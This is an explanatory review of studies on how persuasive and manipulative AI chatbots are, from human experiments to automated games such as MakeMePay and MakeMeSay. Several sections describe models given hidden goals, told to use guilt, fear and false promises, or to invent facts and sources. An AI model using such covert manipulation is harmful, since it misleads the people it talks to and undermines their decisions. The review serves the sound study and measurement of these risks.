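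The methods section of the Levers preprint describes no correction for multiple comparisons. Its main results would easily remain significant after one, since the advantage of the instruction to use facts is about ten standard errors from zero. The gap between the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is less certain, with a p-value of 0.004. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs of models in the third experiment, but not after one for 13 or more tests. Researchers have to decide which tests to correct together, and they should do so in the preregistration.

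### Combining seven studies of AI and human persuaders

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, which can give a more precise average than any one of them. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The search ended in May 2025 and produced 112 separate records. Seven studies met the criteria, providing 12 estimates from 17,422 participants.

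The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither side had a clear advantage. On a scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, that difference is about 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.6.

The meta-analysis averages very different comparisons. Some studies compared short texts by GPT-3 with texts by people, while others had Claude models hold conversations. One measured quiz answers, several measured policy attitudes, and one measured how effective a message seemed, which doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't contradict the later experiments in which newer models beat debaters and canvassers.

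The results varied far more than chance would explain. An estimated 76% of the variation was due to real differences between studies (the I² statistic). A rough calculation from the published figures, treating all 12 estimates as equally precise, suggests that the true difference in another study of this kind could range from about 6 points in favour of humans to about 8 in favour of AI.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies with three moderators: the model, the subject, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. None made a significant difference alone. In a test of all three together, the moderators accounted for 82% of the variation, and single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 standard deviations.

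That is a huge effect, but the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. In their table of included studies, every GPT-3 estimate comes from a single message and every Claude estimate from a conversation. So only two GPT-4 studies separate the effect of format from that of the model, and they differ in topic, with one about politics and the other about health. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when other factors were equal, which is hard to believe. The table lists five estimates from conversations, but the test of format alone uses four, and with so few estimates, misclassifying one could affect the result.

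### Looking for missing studies

If journals prefer striking results, a meta-analysis will miss some studies with unremarkable ones. Egger's test checks for this bias by testing whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones. In Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the overall pattern, found none. They conclude that the risk of publication bias is low.

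Neither method can show much with 12 estimates from seven studies. Trim-and-fill could easily fail to detect missing studies. Egger's test can also react to genuine differences between small and large studies, and the researchers attribute much of the asymmetry to one small study that gave GPT-4 personal information about its opponent. They may be right, but personalization had a tiny effect in the Levers experiments, so it is also plausible that the small study exaggerated the effect.

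There is also more direct evidence of missing results. The researchers excluded four other studies, a large number compared with the seven they kept, because the papers lacked the necessary statistics and their authors did not supply enough of them.

The result also depends on which studies are included. An alternative version of the meta-analysis in *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* included eight studies and found a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to answer a similar question and found a difference of 0.14 in favour of AI (interval 0.06 to 0.23). The system used 20 estimates from eight studies, five of which were among the seven in the original meta-analysis. It also accepted a broader range of control messages and wrongly included a study that measured which messages people preferred.

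Taherinezhad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original meta-analysis, say that the two results broadly agree because they differ by less than 0.20 standard deviations. But 0.20 standard deviations is 5.6 points on the scale above, more than AI's 4.6-point lead over champion debaters. By this standard, a study that found no difference could count as agreeing with one that found a clear AI lead.

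### Repeating a study when the model has changed

Researchers replicate an experiment by repeating it with new participants. They can reprint a leaflet exactly, but a chatbot may have changed even if its name hasn't. In the Levers experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. A paper that identifies its model only as "GPT-4o" therefore omits the version, which could matter more than the choice of instructions given to the model.

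Researchers should at least report the dated version of the model, its full instructions, its text-generation settings, and any tools it could use, such as web search. They should also save the transcripts so that, if the company withdraws the model, other researchers can still count the claims again or check the facts. Those researchers can also show the original messages to new participants, but only as fixed text, because the original model could no longer respond to the new participants' replies.

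Open-weight models make replication easier. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone who keeps a copy can run the same model years later. Its wording will usually vary between conversations, but its general behaviour won't change. The Levers experiments used both open and closed models, and the researchers published their code. Other teams can still run the same Llama and Qwen models, but they can repeat the work with GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 only if OpenAI and xAI still offer them.

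Measurements can depend on a closed model too. The accuracy scores in the Levers experiments came from one that searched the web in April and May 2025. Even the same model could find different pages in a later search, so researchers should keep the original scores and sources.

Researchers can compare studies over time by including the same open model in each. If its effect falls from 6 points to 4 between two studies, the participants, the issues or wider circumstances have probably changed. Researchers can then compare a newer model's effect with the open model's effect in the same study, rather than with a figure from an older study.

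A replication may also fail because of the replicators' choices. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, show that the usual freedom in design and analysis makes it easy to publish a failure to replicate a real effect. In chatbot research, a team could produce such a failure by choosing a weaker model, a shorter conversation or an issue on which people have firmer views. Replicators should therefore preregister their design as well, ideally after asking the original researchers whether it is a fair test.

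### The canvassing study that never added up

In December 2014, *Science* published *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), which claimed that a single conversation with a gay canvasser could increase support for same-sex marriage. The reported effects were large and lasted for more than a year. Broockman and Kalla were impressed and began to plan their own study.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used LaCour and Green's data to plan their own study, as a researcher would for a power calculation. They were surprised that nearly 90% of participants had apparently answered the follow-up survey, and that participants' ratings of gay people on a 0 to 100 scale were far more stable than such ratings usually are. Earlier ratings and the treatment together accounted for 92.5% of the variation in later ones. A researcher who trusted that figure would plan for only about 230 people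 per group, instead of the 3,073 given by the basic formula.

Broockman and Kalla's pilot survey in May 2015 had a much lower response rate. They contacted the survey firm that they believed had done the original work, and it said that it knew nothing about the project. They then returned to the data and worked with the statistician Peter Aronow. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), they describe what they found:

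- The starting ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, although the participants supposedly came from Los Angeles County. Ratings in six other comparison samples were clearly different.
- People often choose round answers such as 50. They did so in the first survey, but the pattern disappeared in every follow-up.
- Changes between surveys followed a perfect bell curve, without a single clear exception among thousands of people.

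Adding random noise to the national survey's answers could produce all of this. Broockman and colleagues first checked that they had the right file by using it to reproduce one of the published estimates exactly.

They could do this only because other researchers had shared data. LaCour's dataset was in a public archive, and although the national survey wasn't generally available, Kalla found a copy in the replication files of an unrelated article. Without that copy, they would have had suspicious patterns but no obvious source for them.

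The statistics alone weren't conclusive, and Broockman and colleagues say no single irregularity proved the case. The retraction that *Science* published on 28 May 2015 also relied on other evidence. McNutt reports in *Editorial retraction* (2015) that LaCour's lawyer confirmed that participants had not received the payments the paper described, and that the paper's statement about its funding was false. LaCour never produced the original survey data. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not.

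Preregistration alone would not have prevented this. UNC's reading list on the case, *High profile study on attitude change concerning gay marriage*, includes an advance registration of the study. A registration can show what researchers planned to do, but not whether they interviewed anyone. For an AI persuasion study, the recruitment company's payment records and server logs of the conversations would be harder to fabricate than a spreadsheet.

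The retraction left open whether doorstep conversations work, which Broockman and Kalla went on to test in their study of transgender rights.

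## Telling manipulation apart from persuasion

Even a large, preregistered study of attitudes may not show whether a chatbot gave people good reasons or misled them. Suppose two chatbots each raise support for a congestion charge by 7 points on a rating scale. One gives accurate figures on traffic and bus times. The other invents a medical report and tells people that their neighbours will despise them for opposing the charge. The treatment effects are identical, so the ratings alone can't distinguish the two.

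Ratings can also miss manipulation that fails. A chatbot that tries to frighten people and only annoys them may have a treatment effect of zero. Researchers therefore have to examine what the chatbot said as well as how ratings changed, and they need a definition of manipulation to do so.

### Where to draw the line

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposes definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation that apply to a model's output and don't require the model to intend anything. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways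 likely to undermine the person's decision-making.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation and persuasion are hard to tell apart in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming a client about their body.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Michael Klenk thinks it is the manipulator's carelessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he holds that a manipulator disregards whether their method reveals reasons for the person to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants.

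The two accounts differ on a method from the Levers experiments, in which a second model picked whichever reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Suppose the chosen reply contains accurate, relevant evidence about the congestion charge. This is rational persuasion on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. On Klenk's account, whoever set up the system is probably manipulating people, because the selection didn't depend on whether the reply gave them a good reason, and the system would have sent a frightening falsehood if that had scored higher.

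El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to a transcript, since Klenk's requires knowing how someone chose their method of influence. But the carelessness that concerns Klenk might not be visible in a transcript full of good arguments.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, even if the resulting decision is good for them. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the new belief or action. Someone who quits smoking because of invented statistics suffers process harm but will probably live longer. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, a person follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient.

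According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people routinely use non-rational influence to put each other at ease. He uses the word more broadly than most, so his disagreement with those who think manipulation always does some harm is partly about which behaviour counts as manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) as a proxy for process harm. They measured how much the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm.

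### Nine experiments in three countries

The DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762).

About two-thirds of participants talked for at least five turns with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. Explicit steering meant instructing the model to use particular manipulative tactics. Non-explicit steering meant giving it the goal but no tactics, and instructing it not to invent misinformation or deceive the person. The remaining third, the control group, read one-sided cards.

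In the policy task, people rated their support for a national policy. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus, or its local equivalent, to a campaigning organization. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safer and a riskier fund. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a £1 bonus in their chosen strategy. In the health task, they chose between two supplements. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial. The researchers invented the organizations, funds and supplements.

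To measure changes in belief, the researchers counted the participants who crossed a threshold. Participants who initially disagreed with the model or cards had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale. Those who had not initially disagreed had "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. A move from 45 to 55 could therefore count as a flip, while a larger move from 5 to 45 could not.

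The paper reports odds ratios, but its counts also give the share of people who showed each outcome:

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
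| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs significantly more often than the cards did. They also increased petition signatures and investments, but not donations or requests for a financial adviser. In health, the model's only significant advantage over the cards was in flips under explicit steering.

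Akbulut and colleagues describe AI manipulation as highly effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health, but this ranking depends largely on the cards used for comparison. Under explicit steering, people strengthened their beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). But 58% of people who read the health cards also strengthened their beliefs, compared with only 17% of those who read the finance cards. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions, and the researchers suggest that the reviews may have been more appealing.

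The model also seems to have been worse at discussing health. Participants rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5 in the health task and above 4 in the other two. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The finance comparison may also have lost more people from its control group, which had 1,020 people, than from its AI groups, which had 1,144 and 1,145. If the researchers assigned people in equal thirds, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. But even if everyone missing from the control group had changed their beliefs, the AI groups would still be well ahead on both belief measures.

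Outcome rates also differed between countries. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but took the follow-up actions more often. The British and American samples differed in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all three that involved money. These comparisons pool the AI and control groups, and the materials also varied by country, such as the policies discussed and the funds Indian participants chose between.

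### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- making people doubt those around them or institutions such as the media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model labelled each reply. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues.

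The labelling model's labels matched those of outside experts on 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of harder cases. The 57% figure probably understates the model's everyday accuracy, because the harder set consisted of replies that an earlier version had flagged and included no obvious negatives.

Humans did not agree on the harder cases either. Experts' agreement was 0.15 with the labelling model and −0.05 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The definitions leave a lot to judgement. For instance, an appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, so a labeller must know how serious the danger is to recognize one.

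False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8%, because the labelling model flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model just had to help someone decide. Neither rate includes the model's concealment of its goal, which many people would consider manipulative in itself.

### Why more cues did not mean more success

On policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a cue. The share of people who flipped was only about 3 percentage points higher than under non-explicit steering, with an interval from roughly −3 to 10, so the extra cues may have increased flipping somewhat or not at all.

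Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. But they measured propensity only for policy, so we don't know how much more often the explicitly steered model used cues in finance and health. In those two domains, explicit steering had significantly larger effects on three of the four belief measures, including a 14-point lead in belief flips on health. Participants also rated the explicitly steered health model as more knowledgeable and helpful, so it may have succeeded partly because it was better to talk to.

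The researchers also compared individual policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning and casting doubt on outside sources correlated with more change in beliefs. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and did not correct for the number of correlations tested.

Appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired because people resented them, or the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting. Researchers could test this by giving two models the same arguments and telling only one to add appeals to guilt.

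### What the efficacy measure includes

The efficacy measure compares AI conversation with one-sided cards rather than with no persuasion. It also counts honest and manipulative influence together. For example, someone might switch positions because of a sound argument in a conversation that also included a guilt trip. The researchers recognize this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

Comparing explicit with non-explicit steering comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, but participants in the non-explicit group also encountered some manipulative cues. A cleaner comparison would include a model that had the same goal but disclosed it and used only accurate, relevant evidence.

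A change of mind is not necessarily harmful. The finance models argued for either fund, so some people moved towards the safer one. People could invest a bonus that would double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing £1 would return about £1.17 on average, which is a reasonable bet. Researchers can't ethically manipulate people into serious losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same tactics would lead someone to risk their savings or abandon a medical treatment.

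### When the researchers define the best choice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring outcome harm by deciding in advance which choices were bad. Each of their 233 participants considered three imaginary situations involving either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Each situation had one option designed to be best and three designed to be harmful, such as a cheap product whose subscription would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

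Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least 10 turns, and rated them again. The neutral version was meant to help the user. A manipulative version had the hidden aim of promoting one harmful option. A second manipulative version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people's preferences shifted.

| Shift | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
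|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but the paper's reported effect sizes match those in the table.

Each group had only about 40 people, and the analysis of these shifts treated each person's three decisions as independent. That exaggerates the precision, because one person's decisions are likely to be similar. But even if each person's three decisions were identical, the gaps in harmful shifts between the neutral and hidden-aim versions would still be about three standard errors from zero.

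Manipulation's share of each gap is harder to determine. The neutral version gave helpful advice, so the gap combines the effects of bad and good advice. Switching from one harmful option to another also counted as a harmful shift. And the choices were hypothetical, so participants had less reason to be careful than those in the DeepMind study, who could invest a real bonus.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, even without established tactics. In the DeepMind policy results, a hidden objective also worked about as well without instructions to manipulate as with them. But Sabour and colleagues' sample was too small to rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points between the two manipulative versions. Both versions also had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with it, so even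 the one without the tactics had more than a hidden objective.

Tactics may also make manipulation easier to notice. When participants gave their general impressions after the purchase decisions, 29% of those who had talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the version without. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence.

The version with tactics relied most on making people feel good, which it did in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. None of the DeepMind study's eight cues covers charm or flattery, so a model that manipulated people this way could have a low propensity score.

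Both papers also report that people were more susceptible on financial decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the hidden aim increased harmful shifts by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 points for emotional problems. Harmful shifts were more common for purchases even with the neutral version. In the DeepMind study, finance stood out partly because so few people strengthened their beliefs in response to the finance cards.

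## Tests by machine-learning teams and what they have been criticized for

Unlike the DeepMind study, many tests of AI persuasion have no human participants. Machine-learning researchers usually evaluate a model by running it on a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results automatically, as in tests of mathematics or programming. In persuasion tests of this kind, a second AI model often plays the person being persuaded, judges the arguments, or does both.

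### Two games between models

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tested several models with two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays a person who has just received $100 and been told to use it rationally. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, reports 1,000 conversations for each comparison, with GPT-4o always playing the target.

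GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of its conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, but it often asked for only $2 or $3. Deep research, OpenAI's system for long research tasks, obtained the most money, 21% of the total available from the target. Which of the two looks more manipulative therefore depends on the measure used.

In MakeMeSay, the persuading model receives a codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get a target model to say it without making the target suspicious. Afterwards the target learns about the game and guesses the codeword. The persuader wins only if the target said the word first and then fails to identify it. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time. Deep research won 24% of the time, less than GPT-4o, although it obtained the most money in the other game.

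Neither game changes anyone's attitudes or behaviour. GPT-4o has no real money to lose, and a person could say "crate" without changing their mind. The games may still show whether a model can steer a conversation covertly. But they were the only persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 report, which rated the model as a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said it was reconsidering its approach. It noted that real-world risk also depends on how content is personalized, distributed and presented over time.

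### Ratings against Reddit replies

Shortly before that, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* included two tests with human raters. One used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected posts and human replies, had its models write their own replies, and asked evaluators to rate how persuasive each reply was from 1 to 5. It used 3,000 ratings to estimate the probability that a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one. The probability was about 80% to 90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI describes as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

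Posters on the forum publicly award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The test didn't use this measure for the AI replies, which went to evaluators instead of the posters. An evaluator may find a reply persuasive without changing their view, either because they already agree with it or because they admire the argument but still reject its conclusion.

A percentile also shows only how replies rank, not how much they differ in persuasiveness. If every AI reply were very slightly more persuasive than every human reply, the model would reach the 100th percentile but persuade hardly any more people than the human writers did.

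In the other test, people imagined seeing two short political messages on social media and chose the more persuasive one. They chose o1's message over GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time. The test didn't include a group that read no message, so a model could win even if neither message persuaded anyone.

### Anthropic's study with human readers

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024) came closer to an ordinary persuasion experiment. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read a roughly 250-word argument for it, and rated it again. The study covered 56 claims on 28 topics, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. Five Claude models wrote arguments under four different instructions. Three people wrote arguments for each claim, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus.

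The human-written arguments persuaded readers most on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Newer models were more persuasive than older models of the same class. The instruction that allowed models to invent facts and sources worked best overall, although inventing information gave no advantage in the later Levers experiments.

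Anthropic describes Claude 3 Opus as roughly as persuasive as humans. Three people rated each argument, which gives about 500 ratings for the human arguments and 670 for each model. If changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1 point, a study of that size would have 80% power only for differences of at least 0.17 points, or nearly 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The study could easily have missed a difference the size of GPT-4's average lead over political consultants, which was about 2 to 3 scale points.

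The control condition is a larger problem. Some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. Anthropic took this as a sign that inattention and response biases had little effect. But people have no reason to change their minds about the freezing point of water, while their ratings of an unfamiliar policy may drift even if they read nothing. They may also be more willing to give the answer they think a researcher wants about space policy than about basic physics. A better control group would have read an unrelated text and then rated the same policy claims again.

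This weakness affects the size of the effects more than the comparison between models, since every policy argument went through the same procedure. Anthropic itself listed many other limitations. The human writers weren't trained persuaders, each reader saw only one message, and nobody measured lasting effects or actions. Demand effects may also have inflated the shifts.

### Models as judges and simulated people

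Anthropic also tried replacing the human readers with models, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements. The company suggests that models may favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

By contrast, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) reports that models did about as well as humans at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognize the better argument in a debate without being able to predict how much it will change a reader's mind. In their comparison of nine tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier research. Automated scores agreed strongly with people when the task was to judge arguments, but agreement was mixed when the scores represented a change in belief or behaviour.

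A simulated persuadee raises a different problem, because its responses partly depend on the researcher's instructions. In one of the nine tests, the persuadee accepted almost every request until it was told to resist. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests with a Claude model instead of GPT-4.1-mini, their usual persuadee, and the rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. These results make it less likely that the rankings reflect one model's quirks, but they don't show whether either model responds as people do.

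Researchers usually test simulated people by comparing their survey answers with those of real people. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong test if the aim is to predict behaviour. They also recommend checking whether an experimental treatment affects simulated people in the same direction, and by about the same amount, as it does real people. Some of them work for Artificial Societies, a company that took part in the research.

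Suppose average support for a congestion charge starts at 55 among both real and simulated people. A chat then raises it by 7 scale points among the real people and by 35 among the simulated ones. The simulation matches the real people's average starting support but overstates the chat's persuasive effect fivefold.

Simulated people also tend to give too narrow a range of answers. In one study that Kutzner and colleagues cite, simulated people's beliefs predicted what they shared almost perfectly, while the association in humans was only moderate. A simulated persuadee might therefore sign a petition whenever it agrees with the cause, whereas some real people agree but never get round to signing.

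### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), removed persuasion. A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

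OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It plausibly failed the last, since opinions can shift gradually and shift back. The severity threshold would also exclude an election swung by propaganda unless it led to harm on that scale. OpenAI said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

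Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report objections to the update from several researchers, including Courtney Radsch, who said it ignored context, such as the danger to children or to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI defended the update, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", the framework's label for risks that need further study before OpenAI can track them.

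By May 2026, OpenAI had partly restored the risk under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian law and the EU Code of Practice, lists it as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, the framework defines tiers of increasing capability and says that OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm. For manipulation, it defines no tiers and calls the approach "exploratory". OpenAI also says monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release.

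Monitoring can catch a covert campaign that a laboratory test would never include, but it detects misuse only after it has begun. It also can't show how much a conversation changed someone's mind unless somebody measures that. The preference for monitoring is somewhat at odds with the EU Code's requirement for a full assessment before release, although such an assessment can use evidence other than tests of the model. Google instead tested Gemini 3 with human participants, using DeepMind's method.

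### Nine tests that should agree

The October 2026 comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues is the best evidence on whether automated tests measure the same ability. They adapted nine published tests, including both OpenAI games, and used the same persuadee and judge wherever a test needed one. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the fifteen models matched their ranking by general capability, which was measured with two standard benchmarks. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

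| The model's task | What the test scores | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Win another model over to an opinion | Change in that model's stated support | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | A judge's preference against GPT-4's justification | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
| Make a human's text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
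| MakeMeSay | Games won | 0.58 |
| Talk a resisting model into a harmless request | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Dollars received | −0.04 |
| Argue for a false claim | How often the reader gives the false answer | −0.57 |
| Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other two models' shift to that answer | Not calculated |

Researchers left the debate test out of most analyses because its results were less stable, partly due to a limit on message length. The average correlation between tests is 0.25 for the other eight and 0.24 for all nine.

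The comparison tests convergent validity, which is whether different measures of the same quality give similar results. If two bathroom scales rank the same people differently by weight, at least one scale is faulty. Persuasiveness has no agreed standard, so Dementaviciute and colleagues could show that the tests were not all measuring the same thing, but not which test was wrong.

Correcting the correlations for noise, with the same formula as for the petition study, changes them little. For two tests with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25 ÷ √(0.82 × 0.90) = 0.29. The average correlation across the eight tests also rose to only 0.29. Researchers commonly look for a correlation of about 0.7 between two measures of the same quality. Before the correction, only the most similar pair of tests reached that level, at 0.73.

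A related idea, discriminant validity, is that a measure shouldn't mainly reflect some other quality. The opinion test had a correlation of 0.90 with the capability ranking, higher than its correlation with any other persuasion test. Some correlation is expected, since capable models may well be more persuasive, but one this high means the test adds little to what a developer would learn from the capability benchmarks.

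Results on the five tests that don't require manipulation were moderately correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56. Results on the three that do (the false-claim test and the two OpenAI games) were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.03) and with the rest (0.06). This is weak evidence of a division between persuasion and manipulation, because the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

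### What refusals do to a score

GPT-4.5 did not refuse MakeMeSay when OpenAI tested it, but Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game in the 2026 comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, refused nearly every conversation in MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, so these models looked like poor manipulators. When the team excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

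That adjustment covers only direct refusals. In the false-claim test, models also declined by correcting the claim, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The share of paragraphs that declined in either way ranged from 12% for EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, from the South Korean company LG, to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that argued as instructed, the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

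Suppose model A declines 80 of 100 requests to mislead and succeeds in 18 of the other 20, while model B declines none and succeeds in 50. If refusals count as failures, A's success rate is 18% and B's is 50%. If only attempts count, A's rate rises to 90% and B's stays at 50%. The first comparison is more useful for judging what the models will do as released, and the second matters more if the concern is that an attacker could remove the safeguards.

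But A's 90% isn't a fair measure of its ability, because the model affected which tasks counted. It may have declined the claims that were hardest to make believable. This is similar to the problem of participants quitting a chat, except that here the persuader drops out. Developers can largely avoid this problem by testing a version of the model from before its final safety training, as OpenAI did in some of its tests, but outside researchers usually can't.

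Researchers can also directly measure models' willingness to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) recorded how often models tried to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with only 35%. Measuring attempts doesn't require human participants, but it can't show whether anyone would have been persuaded.

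### The case for automated tests

The strongest argument for automated tests is that they can cover extreme topics, since no responsible researcher would try to radicalize volunteers to see whether a model could do it. Automated tests are also quick to repeat. OpenAI ran its automated safety evaluations throughout GPT-4.5's training, which would be very hard to do with a fresh sample of people for each version. Researchers can also give every model the same questions and the same persuadee.

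Cost is a weaker argument, at least for a final release. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, detecting a 2.3-point difference between two models takes about 845 people per model. If each person spends 15 minutes at £12 an hour, comparing a new model with its predecessor would cost about £5,000 in participants' pay. A large developer could easily afford that, though testing many versions, issues and languages would cost far more.

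Researchers could also check the automated tests against human experiments by running both on the same models and comparing the rankings. They would need many models for this. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 with fifteen models but 0.5 with five, which is too large to distinguish a good test from a useless one. Testing fifteen models on 845 people each would cost roughly £38,000 in pay, and the check might have to be repeated as models change. It would also be limited to persuasion that is safe to try on people.

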